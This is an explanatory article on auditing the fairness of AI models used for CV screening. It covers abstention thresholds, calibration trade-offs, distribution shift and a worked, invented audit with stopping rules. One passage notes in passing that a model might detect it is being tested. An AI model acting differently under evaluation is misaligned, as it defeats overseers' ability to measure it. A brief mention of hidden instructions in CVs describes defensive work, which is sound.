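Setting a separate threshold for each group can still leave one group worse off. If the employer lowers group B's threshold until the model answers 90% of that group too, and the extra answers are right 77% of the time, accuracy in group B falls to about 80% and the accuracy gap grows to 15 points. If the employer requires equal accuracy instead, group B waits longer. When Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to a 5% error rate, the interfaces still handled 17 to 19 points more of the English requests than of the average other language. Translating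 the requests into English worked better, and nearly closed the gap at the 0.9 threshold.

Fairness training can also undermine abstention. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small classifier to flag toxic comments. Giving rare groups more weight in training made the model better at ranking harmless comments about them below toxic ones, but the calibration gap between comments mentioning white people and comments mentioning no group grew from 8 points to 23. A second method, group DRO, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, made calibration more even across groups, but only by making it bad for all of them. Errors became more common as that model abstained more. Jones and colleagues had recommended group DRO because it made abstention help every group in their experiments. Surana computed intervals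 by resampling the test comments, not by repeating the training, so it is hard to tell how general the failure is.

A well-established fairness standard for uncertainty can lead to less equal results between groups once people use a model's output. A model can express doubt by giving a list of possible answers, with a longer list when the model is less sure. The usual standard is that the list should contain the right answer equally often for every group. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists on 600 people who classified photos, biographies or voice recordings. In all three tasks, the benefit to people's accuracy differed more between groups with lists that met the standard than with ordinary lists. In the photo task, lists that met the standard improved the odds of a right answer by 37% when the person pictured was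 younger and apparently reduced them by 9% when the person was older, although the reduction could be due to chance. The lists had to be longer for groups that were difficult to classify in order to contain the right answer often enough, and long lists are less helpful.

### Calibrated scores with unequal errors

Two of the standard tests can contradict each other even if the model is as good as its information allows. In this invented case, the tool gives every applicant a score of 0.8 or 0.2 and interviews those with 0.8:

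| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants scored 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 are suitable | 20, of whom 16 are suitable |
| Applicants scored 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 are suitable | 80, of whom 16 are suitable |
| Suitable applicants who get an interview | 80% | 50% |
| Unsuitable applicants who get an interview | 20% | 6% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, since 80% of the people scored 0.8 are suitable and 20% of those scored 0.2 are. Yet a suitable person in group B is much less likely to get an interview than one in group A, because half of group A is suitable but only 32% of group B is.

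Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this is unavoidable. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is suitable, $x$ the average score of its unsuitable members and $y$ the average score of its suitable ones. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal $p$:

$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{x}{1-y}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

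If errors are balanced, $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, so $p$ must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $x=0$ and $y=1$ and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly satisfying all the conditions requires nearly equal shares or nearly perfect prediction.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gets around part of this problem by keeping the scores calibrated and equalizing errors only in the decisions made from them. In the example, the employer could interview 34 of group A's 50 high scorers, chosen by lottery, and all of group B's high scorers plus about 6 of its low scorers. About 54% of suitable people and 14% of unsuitable people in each group would then get an interview. But two applicants with the same score would have different chances of an interview because of their group, which discrimination law may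 forbid if the groups are men and women.

The theorem also takes the labels as given. If the recruiters who judged suitability undervalue group B, then 32% is too low, and some of the apparent conflict comes from their judgments.

### Fairness in one population and not in the next

A model that is fair in one population may not be fair in another. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model on American photographs to recognize skin conditions. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on American test cases, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. In a second study, a model trained in general intensive-care units predicted which patients would stay longer than three days. Its largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in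 both general and cardiac units. An auditor who compared only the size of the gap would have missed that patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups the model served badly in general units but among those it served well in cardiac units.

Schrouff and colleagues then tested what had changed in Colombia and found that the patients were older and that the mix of conditions and the pictures were different. Many remedies assume that only one of these changes, but the move to Pune would probably change everything at once, as in Colombia. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that causal models can resolve conflicts between fairness, robustness and other goals, but this requires a causal diagram, and nobody has a good one for free-form CVs.

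Guarantees can fail in the same way. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let small language models abstain on exam questions so that at most 10% of their answers would be wrong. When the mix of subjects and difficulty changed, a single threshold exceeded that limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each group kept errors within the limit for two of the three models on one of the two exams, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

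Remedies for unfairness don't always carry over from one dataset to another either. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) studied three models that match pictures with descriptions. The usual measure of confidence was the gap between the scores of the best and second-best descriptions. On photos of birds, when the models used this measure to answer about 80% of pictures and abstained on the rest, the share answered for the worst-served group was 13 to 22 points below average. Using the best description's score alone reduced this shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised the error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it was no better than adding random noise. Noise is a useful control because abstaining at random would treat all groups equally without helping any of them.

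Training for robustness can widen gaps. Adversarial training shows a model inputs that someone has altered to mislead it. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) reports that this can raise average robustness while creating severe disparities, and that larger alterations in training widen them. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Benz and colleagues that accuracy under attack could differ by over 30 points between classes. Those classes are the labels the model assigns, not groups of people, so this is only indirect evidence about applicants. It is still a good reason to check for gaps between groups after training a screening model to ignore, for example, hidden instructions in CVs.

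### Difficulties that all these tests share

Open-ended output has no answer key, so auditors often use another language model as a judge. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the judge's labels differed from people's by more than 5% in six of ten languages. A measured gap between groups might therefore come from the judge. Refusals can also distort comparisons between groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) points out that accuracy figures usually leave refusals out, although they may affect some groups more often than others. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), models mostly declined to answer ambiguous questions, so measures based on favourable answers revealed little about fairness. An audit should count refusals and deferrals as outcomes.

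When a model's weights are closed, even the probabilities outsiders see may be incomplete. The gpt-6-luna interface rounded them to two decimals. The name also had no version number, so customers can't tell from it whether the model has changed. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on generative AI and found that inconsistent documentation makes it hard to compare successive releases.

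The model may also have seen the test. Published questions and sample CVs can end up in training data, and Raza and colleagues found that most evaluations stay the same over time. CVs written after the model's release avoid this, although a model might still detect that it is being tested. Auditors can also spoil a test by adjusting their methods until the result looks good. Sahoo and colleagues fixed their settings before the final run on the test pictures, and disclosed that they had already run the bird pictures once.

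### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the employer wants the payroll tool to decide on a CV alone whenever its confidence is at least 0.9, and to pass all others to a recruiter. The provider returns probabilities, and the tool gives its verdict before its reason. The results below are invented, and the margins are approximate 95% intervals for these sample sizes.

The employer first writes a plan, following Cresswell's advice to rank the goals with the people affected before anyone measures anything. The plan sets three limits:

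- The accuracy of automatic decisions may differ between groups by at most 5 points.
- The share of people who wait for a recruiter may differ by at most 10 points.
- Applicants receive the tool's written reasons only if at least 80% of them pass an editing test in every group.

The auditor collects 2,400 recent British CVs, half from people with a career break of six months or more. Two recruiters grade each CV for suitability. They see total years of experience instead of employment dates, so they can't mark people down for a break. At three minutes per CV, the grading takes 240 hours and is probably the largest cost. The auditor holds back half of the graded CVs to test any later repair, and uses another 300 ungraded ones to set up the prompt and, later, for monitoring.

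Some groups will be too small to judge. Salem and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 30 examples, but even a group with 30 automatic decisions and no mistakes could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. People in such groups should get a human decision until there is more data.

**Stability.** The auditor runs the first 1,200 CVs through the model twice, unchanged, and 3% of verdicts (±1 point) differ between runs. The auditor compares the effects of name swaps and other edits with this baseline.

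**Accuracy and confidence.** Average confidence is within 2 points of accuracy overall, but splitting the results by career break gives the same figures as for groups A and B above. Automatic decisions are 95% accurate for people without a break and 82% for people with one, a difference of 13 points (±4.4). The shares of each group who wait differ by 30 points (±4.6). Both differences exceed their limits, so the tool may not decide alone about people with career breaks. The accuracy gap grew from 10 to 13 points with abstention, but the margin of error on that increase is about 3.2 points, so the auditor can't conclude that abstention made the gap worse.

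**Names.** The audit runs each CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The interview rates differ by half a percentage point (±1.2), so there is no sign that the name matters. But women make up 70% of the people with career breaks in this sample and 40% of those without. If waiting depends only on the break, 29% of women and 20% of men have to wait.

**Reasons.** For 150 rejections from each group, the auditor changes the factor the tool gave as its reason and, separately, makes an equally long edit to an irrelevant line. A reason passes if the first edit raises the probability of "interview" by at least 10 points more than the second. The pass rate is 66% for people without a break and 48% for people with one, a difference of 18 points (±11). In 51 of the 78 failures in the second group, closing the break raises the probability by that margin. The tool often penalizes the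 break but gives a different reason, so the employer may not send the tool's reasons to applicants.

Comparing the length or tone of the reasons would also need a control. When Veldanda changed only the name in a prompt, five models' explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. But the test was whether the absolute difference was above zero, which is true of any two texts of unequal length. The right control is the difference between explanations for two names from the same group.

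In Pune, local recruiters grade 200 CVs, and the tool judges 74% of them correctly (±6 points), compared with 85% in Britain (±2 points). It isn't allowed to decide alone there. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between groups is 12 points, so the auditor can't say whether the tool is fair in Pune. Measuring that difference to within 5 points would take about 600 CVs per group.

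**Repair and retest.** The employer now gives the model total experience instead of dates, as the recruiters had. The auditor opens the locked 1,200 CVs and repeats every British test, including those the tool had passed. These are the main results:

| | Before: no break, break | After: no break, break |
|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 90%, 60% | 84%, 80% |
| Accuracy of automatic decisions | 95%, 82% | 92%, 90% |
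| Stated reasons that pass | 66%, 48% | 64%, 62% |
| Difference between average confidence and accuracy, all applicants | 2 points | 4 points |

The repair helped people with breaks a great deal. It may also have made decisions about everyone else less accurate and the confidence scores less reliable, which a fairness test alone would not have shown. The shares of the two groups who wait now differ by 4 points (±4.3), within the limit. The accuracy gap is 2 points (±3.6). It could be as large as 5.6, so the audit hasn't shown that it is below 5. Auditing about 1,750 CVs instead of 1,200 would have narrowed the margin enough to show this, if the gap stayed at 2 points.

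On this evidence, the tool may automatically invite applicants in Britain to interview, while a recruiter reads every CV it would reject, without seeing its decision first. These readings supply the missing grades within a few months. Because the written reasons still fail too often, rejected applicants get the result of rerunning the tool on an edited version of their own CV.

**Stopping.** Every week the employer reruns the 300 monitoring CVs. About 9 verdicts should differ from the originals by chance. An alarm set at 18 differences would go off falsely about once in four years, but would almost always catch an update that changed a tenth of the verdicts. Automatic decisions stop the same day if the alarm goes off, if the provider announces a new model, or if the employer starts using the tool for another job or country. They also stop if a monthly count shows that the share of people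 who have to wait is over 10 percentage points higher in one group than in another, or if new grades put the whole interval for the accuracy gap above 5 points. Recruiters then read every CV until the tool passes the full audit again, on CVs never used to test it before.
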